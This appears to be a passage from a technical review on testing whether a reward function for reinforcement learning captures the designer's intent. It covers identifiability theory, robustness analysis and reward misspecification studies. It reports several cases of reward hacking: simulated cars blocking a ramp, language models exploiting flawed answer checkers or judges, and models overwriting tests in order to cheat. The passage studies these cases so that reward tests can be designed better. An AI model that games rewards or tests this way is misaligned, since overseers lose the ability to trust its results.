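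A version that needs less computation could reuse rewards that a language model has already written. The tester can pick two that scored equally well in the original environment, train an agent on each in a few changed environments, and keep the environments where the two agents behave differently.

### Varying a robot's physics

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended Eureka to real robots. It used domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training to help the policy work in the real world. GPT-4 was told to include safety terms and wrote a reward, which the researchers used to train an agent under the default physics. They then froze the agent's policy and changed one physical property at a time, such as friction, motor strength or added weight, to find the range in which the policy still succeeded. Within those limits, GPT-4 proposed 16 sets of narrower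 ranges. The researchers trained new PPO agents on the same reward with each set, using three seeds, and tested them on a real four-legged robot.

The table shows the robot's average speed on a five-metre track. The target was 2 metres per second, and all the agents had trained on the same reward.

| Physics during training | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 16 sets of ranges from GPT-4, within the limits | 1.66 |
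| Ranges chosen by human designers | 1.35 |
| Default physics only | 1.21 |
| Random ranges within the limits | 0.98 |
| Ranges from GPT-4, without the limits | 0.09 |

In the last row, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily and dangerously that the researchers counted their speed as zero. The reward was not at fault, since it produced good walking in the first row. The physics probably varied too much for the agents to learn. A tester who had used only the last row's ranges would have rejected a good reward.

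The ranges in the first row have the opposite weakness as a test, because they include only physics under which an existing policy had already succeeded. They therefore leave out the environments most likely to reveal a problem. In the button example, requiring 60% success would limit p to between 0 and 0.4. Such limits are sensible for training a robot, but a tester should also try values outside them, with an agent trained on the task metric for comparison.

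The real robot exposed one reward, which the original Eureka wrote without safety instructions. The policy trained with it did not walk at all, while the policy trained with safety terms in its reward reached 1.21 metres per second. Both policies trained under default physics only. Ma and colleagues explain that a policy can score well in simulation by overexerting the motors, so rewards without safety terms may look better there. No agent trained on the real robot, so this comparison tests the policies rather than whether either reward could train an agent there.

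*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses changes in physics to improve the reward. Agents train in one set of environments, and an evolutionary search adjusts the reward shaping based on their scores in a second set with different transition probabilities. On simulated robots, the resulting agents did as well in a third, unseen set as in training, while plain PPO did much worse there. Because these agents didn't retrain in the unseen environments either, the result shows that the shaping produced adaptable policies, but not that it could train a new agent under the new physics.

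### When the policy is at fault

The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had trained on the right reward, and Langosco and colleagues give several other examples of such goal misgeneralisation. In Keys and Chests, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens with a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

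A tester can't reliably infer the reward a policy was trained on from its behaviour. In CoinRun, PPO's value network, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values at the wall that ends each level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. The value network and the policy had learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

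More varied training levels can prevent this, but the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coins over the last 20% of each CoinRun level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. Agents kept relying on its usual location until this region was quite large.

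The candidate reward an agent earns in the new environment gives a first indication of what went wrong. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that misgeneralises scores poorly on the reward it trained on, while one that exploits a wrong reward scores highly. For example, an agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, whereas one that removes all the goal blocks would earn a high learned reward.

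Retraining in the changed environment exposes a wrong reward more clearly than testing an already trained policy there. In the button example, a policy trained on the true reward at p = 0.3 presses "left". If a tester moves that policy to p = 0.6 without retraining, it reaches the goal 40% of the time, as often as a policy trained on the wrong reward. After retraining at p = 0.6, the agent with the true reward presses "right" and succeeds 60% of the time, while the agent with the wrong reward still presses "left".

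## What does agreement across environments prove mathematically?

If a candidate reward and the true reward produce exactly the same policy in two sufficiently different environments, they can differ only by a constant. The proof applies to agents that choose their actions with a particular kind of randomness, and it includes a way to check whether two environments are different enough. But real tests don't meet its conditions, and some differences between rewards can't be detected no matter how many environments are used.

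### Many rewards fit one policy

Even a complete description of the optimal policy in a single environment does little to identify the reward behind it. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, and a reward of 1 for whatever action a given policy takes and 0 for the others makes that policy optimal. The reward for pressing "left" in the slip-probability example was of the second kind. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several rewards often fit the data equally well, even when the data is unlimited.

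Researchers call a reward identifiable if only one reward fits the observed behaviour, apart from changes that don't matter. Most of this theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, but it also applies to testing. If a candidate reward trains the same policy as the true reward, the candidate is one of the rewards that fit that policy, and the question is how many others also fit.

### Potential-based shaping and its converse

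Potential-based shaping is a harmless source of ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. The reason is that the added terms, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), cancel along a trajectory. Over T steps they sum to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The second term depends only on the agent's starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

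Bonuses that don't cancel can change which policy is optimal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. A potential-based bonus would have penalised riding away by as much as it rewarded riding back.

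Shaping can still affect how fast agents learn, as it did for Sapora and colleagues' simulated robots. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with different value estimates. Shaping can therefore speed up or slow down learning, depending on how good the potential is.

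Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that potential-based shaping is the only addition that preserves the optimal policies under all transition probabilities. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed in *Calculus on MDPs* that this result holds even if some transitions are known to be impossible, such as jumping across a gridworld, provided the agent could in principle control which of the remaining transitions happens.

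The converse is about additions that are safe for every original reward, so it doesn't guarantee that every difference other than shaping between a candidate and the true reward will show up in some environment. For example, doubling a reward means adding the reward to itself, which usually isn't shaping, but the doubled reward has the same optimal policies as the original in every environment. The converse also doesn't specify which environments to use for testing, or how many.

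### Why randomness in the policy helps

An ordinary optimal policy reveals only which action is best in each state. Stronger results are possible for agents that maximise reward plus λ times the entropy of their action choices, where λ sets how much the agent values variety. Such an agent takes every action with some probability, and takes better actions more often:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − v(s)) / λ).

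Here v(s) is the best total, including the entropy bonus, that the agent can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) is the same total if it takes action a first. We can calculate from the probabilities how much better one action is than another, in units of λ.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, used this to describe every reward that fits a given policy. By definition, Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

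r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ and the sum runs over all s′. Cao and colleagues proved that any function v will do. Each choice produces a different reward with the same optimal policy.

In a gridworld with 100 squares and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy gives only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each square must add up to 1. This leaves 100 unknowns, which are the values v(s), one per square.

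Training on two very different rewards can therefore produce identical agents. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". The true reward is 1 for each step that begins in B and 0 otherwise. The candidate gives 1 for switching in A, −1 for switching in B and 0 for staying in either state. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, an agent trained on either reward picks the action that leads to B 62% of the time, whichever state it is in. The two rewards satisfy the formula for fitting the same policy, since the candidate minus the true reward is w(s) − 0.5w(s′), with w(A) = 0 and w(B) = −2.

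### Two environments and the rank condition

A second environment can remove this freedom, because the same reward has to fit both policies. Let the environments have transition probabilities T₁ and T₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and let the agents' policies be π₁ and π₂. The true reward r then has two expressions:

r(s, a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) v₁(s′)
r(s, a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) v₂(s′).

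Suppose a candidate produces the same two policies. It has two expressions of the same form, with the same logarithms but different value functions. Subtracting the true reward from the candidate cancels the logarithms. If w₁ and w₂ are the differences between the value functions, then

candidate − r = w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) w₂(s′).

The second equality has to hold for every state and action, which gives |S| × |A| equations for 2|S| unknowns, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In matrix form, each action a contributes the rows

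( I − γ₁T₁ₐ , −(I − γ₂T₂ₐ) ),

where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for that action and I is the identity matrix. Stacking the rows for all the actions gives one tall matrix, and the pair (w₁, w₂) has to be a vector that this matrix turns into zero.

Setting w₁ to c/(1 − γ₁) and w₂ to c/(1 − γ₂) in every state is always a solution, because both sides then equal c. This solution corresponds to adding c to every reward. The rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent equations it contains, is therefore at most 2|S| − 1.

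If the rank is exactly 2|S| − 1, there are no other solutions, so the candidate equals the true reward plus a constant. If the rank is lower, another solution exists, so a reward can differ from the true one by more than a constant and still produce both policies. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) proved this "if and only if" version in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Cao and colleagues had stated an equivalent condition in a form harder to check.

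*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the identification condition in terms of reward shaping. The reward cannot be identified if one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

The matrix contains no rewards or policies, so a tester who knows the transition probabilities can compute its rank before training anything. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair reached the required rank of 35. The condition was also met by two versions of a 100-square gridworld that differed only in whether 40% or 20% of moves went to a random neighbouring square.

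Even the leftover constant can matter. The theorem assumes that the task never ends or that its final state keeps giving the constant as reward forever. Simulators usually provide no reward after an episode ends, so a constant can give an agent a reason to prolong or shorten the episode, as a coin-toss reward with a positive average can.

### One environment, two discount factors

A tester can also keep the environment the same and change only the discount factor. The transition table for each action is then the same on both sides, and rearranging the equation gives

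w₁ − w₂ = Tₐ(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂) for every action a.

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. For any two actions a and b,

(Tₐ − T_b)(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂) = 0.

The reward is identifiable up to a constant if these difference matrices, stacked together, have rank |S| − 1. In the example with states A and B, the tables are

T_stay = [1 0; 0 1], T_switch = [0 1; 1 0],

where a semicolon separates rows. Their difference is [1 −1; −1 1]. The second row is −1 times the first, so the rank is 1. This equals |S| − 1, and the reward is identifiable. In detail, γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ must have the same value in A and B, which makes w₁ − w₂ constant too, and both can be true only if w₁ and w₂ are themselves constant.

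If the two actions have identical effects, their difference is [0 0; 0 0], with rank 0, and the reward is not identifiable. For example, if both buttons send the agent to A or B at random, a reward for being in A and a reward for being in B produce the same behaviour at every discount factor, because the agent can't influence where it goes.

The table shows what happens to the earlier candidate when the tester changes the discount factor or swaps what the two buttons do. The last column is for a version that rewards the actual move: 1 for going from A to B, −1 for going from B to A and 0 for staying put. The figures are the probability that the agent chooses to be in B next, with λ = 1.

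| Conditions | True reward | Candidate that pays for the button | Candidate that pays for the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, original buttons | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| γ = 0.9, original buttons | 71% | 52% | 52% |
| γ = 0.5, buttons swapped | 62% | 18% | 62% |

Changing the discount factor shows that both candidates are wrong, while swapping the buttons shows this only for the candidate that rewards the button press. The candidate that rewards the move equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 2 and γ = 0.5. While γ stays at 0.5, changing the transition probabilities cannot distinguish this candidate from the true reward, and for the same reason the candidate does no harm. At γ = 0.9 the shaping terms no longer cancel, because the reward was built with γ = 0.5.

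One environment can be enough if both rewards depend only on the state, as in Fu and colleagues' proof. Rolland and colleagues note that the same rank condition then applies, with a single discount factor. A tester can read a generated reward's code to check that it depends only on the state, but has to assume that the true reward does too.

### When a further environment adds nothing

A tester who cares about only one new environment doesn't need full identification. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for this case too. Agreement in environments 1 and 2 guarantees agreement in environment 3 exactly when seeing the true reward's policy in environment 3 wouldn't rule out any more rewards.

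The environments worth adding are those where the existing results don't already guarantee a pass. If passing in two environments doesn't guarantee passing in a third, some wrong reward would pass in the first two and fail in the third.

Agreement at two discount factors, for example, does not always guarantee agreement at a third. Rolland and colleagues constructed a counterexample with three states and two actions. They also proved that the guarantee holds if one action's transition table commutes with all the others, meaning that taking that action before or after any other gives the same probabilities of where the agent ends up. A true "do nothing" action, which leaves the state unchanged, always has this property, so in any environment with one, agreement at two discount factors guarantees agreement at all others.

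### A variable the agent can't influence

Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of tests can identify the reward in environments with an exogenous variable, one whose next value depends only on its current value. Typical examples are weather and prices in a simulation of stock trading on historical data.

Suppose a reward function adds 5 on every rainy day, whatever the agent does. The agent can't affect the weather, so this bonus raises every policy's expected return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best, even if the tester makes rain more or less frequent. Yet the bonus isn't a constant, because it depends on the weather. The same is true if each kind of weather has its own bonus.

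In their windy gridworld, the wind pushes the agent one extra step in a random direction. Observing up to four agents in environments with different wind patterns narrowed down the reward, but observing more didn't narrow it further. Agents trained on the recovered reward also behaved optimally under new wind patterns, so the remaining ambiguity didn't affect behaviour.

A model of company investment gave a similar result. Its 400 states combine a firm's capital with a productivity level that the firm can't influence. The stacked matrix for two versions of the model had rank 552, far below the required 799, but the two versions met the weaker condition for transfer to a third. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales and investment, the two versions were enough to identify it exactly.

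A bonus for rain is harmless only as long as the agent can't influence the rain, or whatever the reward function uses to detect it. If the agent can later reach the rain sensor, the bonus gives it a reason to pour water on the sensor. Tests in the earlier environments could not have revealed this, because the agent couldn't do that in any of them.

### Rewards that depend on where the agent ends up

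The two-environment theorem covers rewards that depend on the state and action. Many generated rewards also depend on the next state, for instance by comparing a robot's position before and after a step. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows for such rewards and finds structure in the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues' analysis doesn't capture.

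A policy depends only on each action's average reward over the states that action may lead to. If an action always leads to the same square, the reward for ending up anywhere else can be any number without affecting the policy. The lava in the earlier robot example had an arbitrary value for much the same reason. Changing the transition probabilities changes the averages, so a reward that matched in one environment can fail in another.

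In a gridworld with 100 squares and four actions, where any action might lead to any square, a reward that depends on the current square, the action and the next square has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 numbers. Shaping accounts for 100 of them, which don't need to be identified because shaping does no harm. The policy from each environment provides at most 300 numbers, so identifying the rest would take at least 39,900 / 300 = 133 environments. If each action could lead to only five squares, the reward would have 2,000 numbers and the minimum would be seven environments.

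### When the policies only nearly agree

All the guarantees so far require exactly equal policies, which no experiment can establish. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly near-agreement between policies can mislead.

One example has two states, and the true reward is 1 in the second state and 0 in the first. The candidate is the true reward multiplied by −1, so it penalises what the designer wants. In one environment, the agent moves to the first state with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the other, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in the first state raises it by β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, so exact policies would show that the candidate is wrong. But when β is small, the agent has almost no influence over where it goes, and both rewards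 produce nearly the same random behaviour.

With β = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, an agent in the first state chooses the better action 50.2% of the time with the true reward and 49.8% with the negated one. According to the earlier sample-size formula for comparing two rewards, detecting this difference would take about 190,000 observed choices from each agent, even if both had learned perfectly.

In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to stay in the second state. An agent with the true reward stays 66% of the time, and one with the negated reward stays 36% of the time. The first two environments have very different transition probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, but this difference doesn't help with testing because the agent has almost no control in either.

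Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. Each environment has a set of changes to the reward that leave its optimal policy the same. The sets for two environments always share the constants, and the angle θ measures how different they are otherwise. It is zero when the rank condition fails. If the true reward's policies are within ε̂ of optimal under the candidate in both environments, then agents trained on the candidate in any other environment are within

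ε = ε̂ / (C sin²(θ/2))

of optimal under the true reward, where C depends on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the guarantee about four times weaker.

The guarantee is usually too weak to use. For the kind of randomness described above, 1/C includes the factors |A| to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ) and exp(2R/(λ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and R = λ = 1, these two factors alone multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst-case bound and that better ones may exist.

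Their experiments were more encouraging. They inferred rewards in a gridworld from agents facing a north wind and an east wind, then trained new agents on these rewards with a south wind, and with no wind but rearranged actions. The rewards transferred better with stronger winds, which make the angle larger.

They also prove that a reward from one environment transfers approximately to environments that are similar enough. A candidate that passes in one gridworld should therefore pass in a slightly different one, so the second pass is weak evidence about environments that differ more.

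### How far real tests are from the theorem

Real agents are rarely optimal, and many don't maximise the mixture of reward and entropy that the theorem assumes. Two agents trained on the same reward with different random seeds usually end up with somewhat different policies, so a small difference between policies doesn't show that the rewards differ. Agents trained on different rewards could also behave alike because they fall short of the optimum in the same way.

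Another problem is that the test compares less than the theorem does. The theorem compares the probability of every action in every state under two rewards, one of which is the true one. The test usually has no agent trained on the true reward, unless the task metric is easy enough to learn from. It compares task scores instead, and a score is a single number, while the policy in the 100-square gridworld contains 300 numbers. If a tester passed any agent that chose B more than half the time, the first candidate would pass in the first two rows of the table, although the second row shows that it differs from the true reward. A high task score in both environments is therefore much weaker evidence than an identical policy in both.

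The transition probabilities are also unknown for most simulated robots, and the number of states is infinite. When the probabilities are estimated, tiny errors can make a matrix that fails the rank condition seem to meet it. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin based on the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to failing the condition. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this value must exceed about 2.5 times the largest error in any estimated transition table.

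In a small gridworld, a tester can meet all the conditions by computing the rank, solving for the exact policies under the candidate and the task metric, and comparing every probability. For larger tasks, the theory mainly helps the tester choose environments. Actions should have clearly different consequences within each environment, and those consequences should change from one environment to the next.

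## What can agreement across conditions not show about intent?

If a candidate reward passes with every learner, seed and environment, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of them. It may still depend on something all the runs shared, such as a task metric that leaves out part of what the designer wants. More runs of the same kind can't rule this out.

### Reliable and valid results

Psychologists who design examinations and questionnaires distinguish reliability from validity. A reliable test gives about the same result each time, while a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. Classical test theory, the traditional mathematical treatment, writes each observed score as X = T + E, where T is the average over endless repetitions and E is random error. Then

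reliability = var(T) / var(X).

The usual name for T is the "true score", which is misleading, because an error that recurs in every repetition is part of T.

Wang and colleagues' variance estimates are roughly reliabilities in this sense, 0.96 for DoorKey 8×8 and 0.07 for Hopper. Random error also limits validity, since a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. The score from a single Hopper run could therefore correlate at most 0.26 with the designer's judgement of the rewards. For DoorKey the limit is 0.98, but the success rate's actual correlation with that judgement could be much lower if the designer cares about something other than reaching the goal.

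### Independent lies

Biologists have a similar problem with simplified models, because any result might come from the simplifications. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) recommended building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results they share. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. Philosophers of science call this method robustness analysis.

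Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates robustness with models of predators and prey. In the simplest model, both populations rise and fall for ever. These cycles disappear when the modeller limits the number of prey, so they depended on a simplification. The simplest model also predicts that a pesticide that kills both species will increase the prey relative to the predators. This result still holds when the number of prey is limited, and also when predators can eat only so much.

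In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) extended the idea to measurements and other ways of establishing a result. He required the methods to be at least partly independent and warned of "illusory robustness" when people assume independence without good evidence.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that models may agree because they share something that need not be true of the world. They considered cases where the modeller knows that every model is false, knows that at least one is true, or doesn't know either. Agreement guarantees a true result only when at least one model is true. For reward tests, the equivalent of a true model is a learning context in which every wrong reward would fail. If a tester knew that one of five contexts was like this, passing in all five would prove the reward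 right, but testers hardly ever know this.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that robustness analysis does use observation, both when the modeller chooses the assumptions the models share and when someone tests the predictions. Weisberg accepts that agreement between arbitrary models confirms nothing. In his account, robustness analysis identifies a conditional statement that the result will follow if a real system has the structure the models share and nothing interferes.

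Similarly, if every run passes, agents trained on this reward will probably behave as intended, provided that the metric captures what the designer wants and future learners can't do anything the tested ones couldn't. Training more agents of the same kind gives no evidence for either condition.

Agreement between measuring instruments can be more convincing than agreement between models. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, imagines several scales from different manufacturers that all show 300 pounds. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all faulty in the same way. She argues that a person's weight causes the reading on a scale, while no such process connects the world to a model's conclusions.

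Training runs are somewhere in between. The reward helps cause the agent's behaviour, so similar behaviour from very different learners is good evidence of what the reward encourages. But the designer's intention affects the grade only through the task metric. Even with scales, as Harris notes, agreement rules out chance but not systematic error. Someone who wears the same heavy boots on every scale will get the same wrong weight from each.

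### Five learners and one shared flaw

Suppose a wrong reward has a 0.2 probability of passing with any one learner. If results from five learners are independent, the probability that it passes with all five is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about one in 3,100.

Now let 0.15 of that 0.2 come from flaws that have no effect on the task metric. A reward with such a flaw passes every time. The other wrong rewards then have to pass with probability 0.05/0.85 = 0.059 to keep the single-learner figure at 0.2, and the probability of n passes is

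0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059ⁿ.

The last two columns show how likely a reward function that passes is to be wrong, assuming that half of all candidates are wrong and that correct ones always pass.

| Learners | All pass, independent | All pass, shared flaw | Reward wrong, independent | Reward wrong, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.153 | 3.8% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.1502 | 0.8% | 13.1% |
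| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.1500 | 0.03% | 13.0% |

With the shared flaw, the first pass lowers the probability that the reward is wrong from 50% to 17%. The next four passes together lower it only to 13%.

Shared errors of this size do occur. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study of nine leading language models used as judges, whose verdicts together carried about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula used earlier for repeated runs of one reward, the correlation between the judges' errors is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3 independent votes.

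### What the metric leaves out

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: directing self-driving cars in traffic, setting COVID-19 restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each faulty reward and graded them on a separate reward that represented the designer's true goal.

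In the insulin task, the faulty reward measured the patient's health risk, while the true goal was a low expected cost, including insulin and hospital visits. Larger neural networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Avoiding one emergency visit saves $1,350, enough to buy about 4,200 units of insulin at $0.32 each, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. A tester who graded agents by health risk would have preferred the larger networks, and repeating the test with other seeds would not have revealed the extra cost.

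That tester might have been right. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient with little money, but a patient with good insurance might prefer the lower risk. No number of training runs can show which patient the designer meant.

The COVID-19 reward covered infections and the severity of restrictions but ignored political cost. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, before intensive care units filled up, which kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low. A metric combining those two quantities would show an improvement, but Pan and colleagues counted the behavior as a failure because strict rules without visible illness may provoke public unrest.

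Measuring a reward's criteria more accurately doesn't add the criteria it lacks. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which language models were trained on scores from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. When a weak judge applied a medical rubric, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Yet judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the rubric was at fault.

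### Learners too weak to find the exploit

Even a good metric can't reveal an exploit that none of the tested agents has found. Pan and colleagues studied this by varying the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. With larger networks, the true reward fell for five of the nine faulty rewards, abruptly in four of them.

| Task | Fault in the reward | Does the true reward fall? | Is the drop abrupt? |
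|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed in place of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID-19 | too little weight on health | no | no |
| COVID-19 | political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
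| Riverraid | a penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | health risk in place of cost | yes | no |

With the average-speed reward, which PBRR later repaired, agents with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks blocked the ramp. Blocking the ramp can earn a higher reward. For example, suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the last car merges and all 20 drive at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If it stops and the others drive at 24, the average is 22.8, although the stopped car never arrives.

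Pan and colleagues labelled 23 policies for this reward as acceptable or problematic, and seven were problematic. Five policies drawn at random from the 23 would all be acceptable 13% of the time. A tester who used only small networks would be much more likely to miss the problem, because agents with small networks generally behaved acceptably. The shift to problematic behaviour is also abrupt, so steady improvement up to a certain network size doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour at the next size up.

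Factors other than network size also mattered. More precise control of the cars' acceleration left the faulty reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true one. More COVID-19 testing, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that undervalued smooth movement eventually lowered the true reward, although larger networks had not exposed this fault.

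Greater ability doesn't always do harm. Riverraid agents trained to stay alive and shoot as little as possible got better at steering as their networks grew, and scored more points by surviving longer. But some found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it was safe and had nothing to shoot.

A faulty reward can also look sensible on ordinary behaviour. Over 30 trajectories per policy, the faulty and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including some where agents later exploited the fault. The correlation was lower after training than at the start, but still high. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that correcting a reward on only a few transitions may be enough to restore near-optimal behaviour. A weak learner may never reach those transitions.

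*Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies, reports the same pattern in language models. In one set of arithmetic experiments, the researchers gave the answer checker a deliberate flaw. When it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When it accepted wrong answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The models didn't exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. The loss of accuracy depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the model used it before training.

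Whether a learner finds an exploit depends partly on chance. In training against one judge of mathematics answers, 5 of 10 runs with different seeds collapsed. If half of all runs collapse, there is a one in eight chance that a test with three seeds will include no collapse. It also depends on prior training. In a coding task where models could overwrite the tests, only two of eight models learned to cheat. In another experiment, six models were first trained on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

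These studies provide little evidence about the largest models. Of the 46 that trained a language model, few trained one with more than 32 billion parameters, and 44 used a model from the Qwen family.

### When the test has chosen the reward

A test gives weaker evidence about a reward if someone used that test to choose the reward. Part of the problem is luck, which retraining on new seeds corrects. But a search also favours rewards that suit the test's peculiarities, and those peculiarities stay the same when the seed changes.

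*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes an imperfect reward for a language model as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable a response really is, s is a feature that the reward favours for no good reason, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Training on r increases s as well as q. The paper gives an example in which the share of acceptable responses falls, although r had looked like a good predictor.

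The same reasoning applies when a search chooses among rewards. Suppose each candidate's test score is the sum of its value to the designer and a part that comes from a gap in the metric. If the two parts are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10 points, the scores have a standard deviation of 14.1. The best of 80 candidates will lead the average by about 34 points, and retraining on new seeds would reproduce the full lead, even though only 17 of those points reflect value to the designer.

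A pass-or-fail test has a similar weakness when most candidates are bad. Suppose a language model writes 100 rewards, and ten are right. If 15% of the wrong ones have a flaw that doesn't affect the metric, an average of 13.5 wrong rewards will pass along with the ten right ones, making about 57% of the passing rewards wrong. Repeating the test would remove none of the wrong ones. If the designer then gives the language model the passing rewards as examples to follow, most of the examples will be wrong.

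Eureka and meta-gradient methods both have this weakness, because they use the task metric to produce the reward.

### When every learner finds the same exploit

Learners can also agree because they have all found the same exploit. If the metric detects it, the grades are consistently bad, which suggests a fault in the reward. For example, if agents with different algorithms and seeds all stop their cars on the ramp, the reward almost certainly encourages stopping there. A successful control run on the true reward would rule out the task being too hard.

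If the metric shares the reward's weakness, the grades are consistently good. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study that trained language models on one judge's verdicts and evaluated them with another, more trusted judge. When the training judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the models learned to produce responses that both judges rated higher than they deserved. These models reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark.

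Runs that agree closely may all be exploiting the reward. An exploit is often simpler than the task, so learners may agree on it more closely than they would on good behaviour. In the study where 5 of 10 seeds collapsed, 88% of the wrongly accepted responses were empty. With a different judge, 94% of the responses became the phrase "Thought Process:". Any language model can produce an empty response, so if the judge that supplied the reward also supplied the metric, very different models could all get nearly perfect scores without answering any questions.

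### Removing one explanation at a time

Agreement still has some value. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) reviews several defences of testing whether a result holds across variations. Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that such tests can show that a result doesn't depend on one particular doubtful assumption. Schupbach considers a new variation useful if it can rule out a rival explanation, which requires that the result would have changed if the rival were true. Houkes and colleagues add that the number of variations doesn't in itself strengthen the result.

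Training on new seeds can rule out a lucky seed as the reason a reward passed. Adding DDQN can show that the reward's success doesn't depend on PPO, which ten more PPO seeds could not show. Both are substantial gains, given how many rewards in Hungry Thirsty worked with only one algorithm.

Each shared cause needs its own remedy. The tester can deal with selection by drawing new contexts after freezing the reward and using them only once.

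If the learners in a test are weak, testers should also try stronger ones, with larger networks, longer training, finer control or better observations. Even then, the test can't rule out exploits that only a still stronger learner would find, so the strongest learner tested should be at least as capable as any that will later train on the reward.

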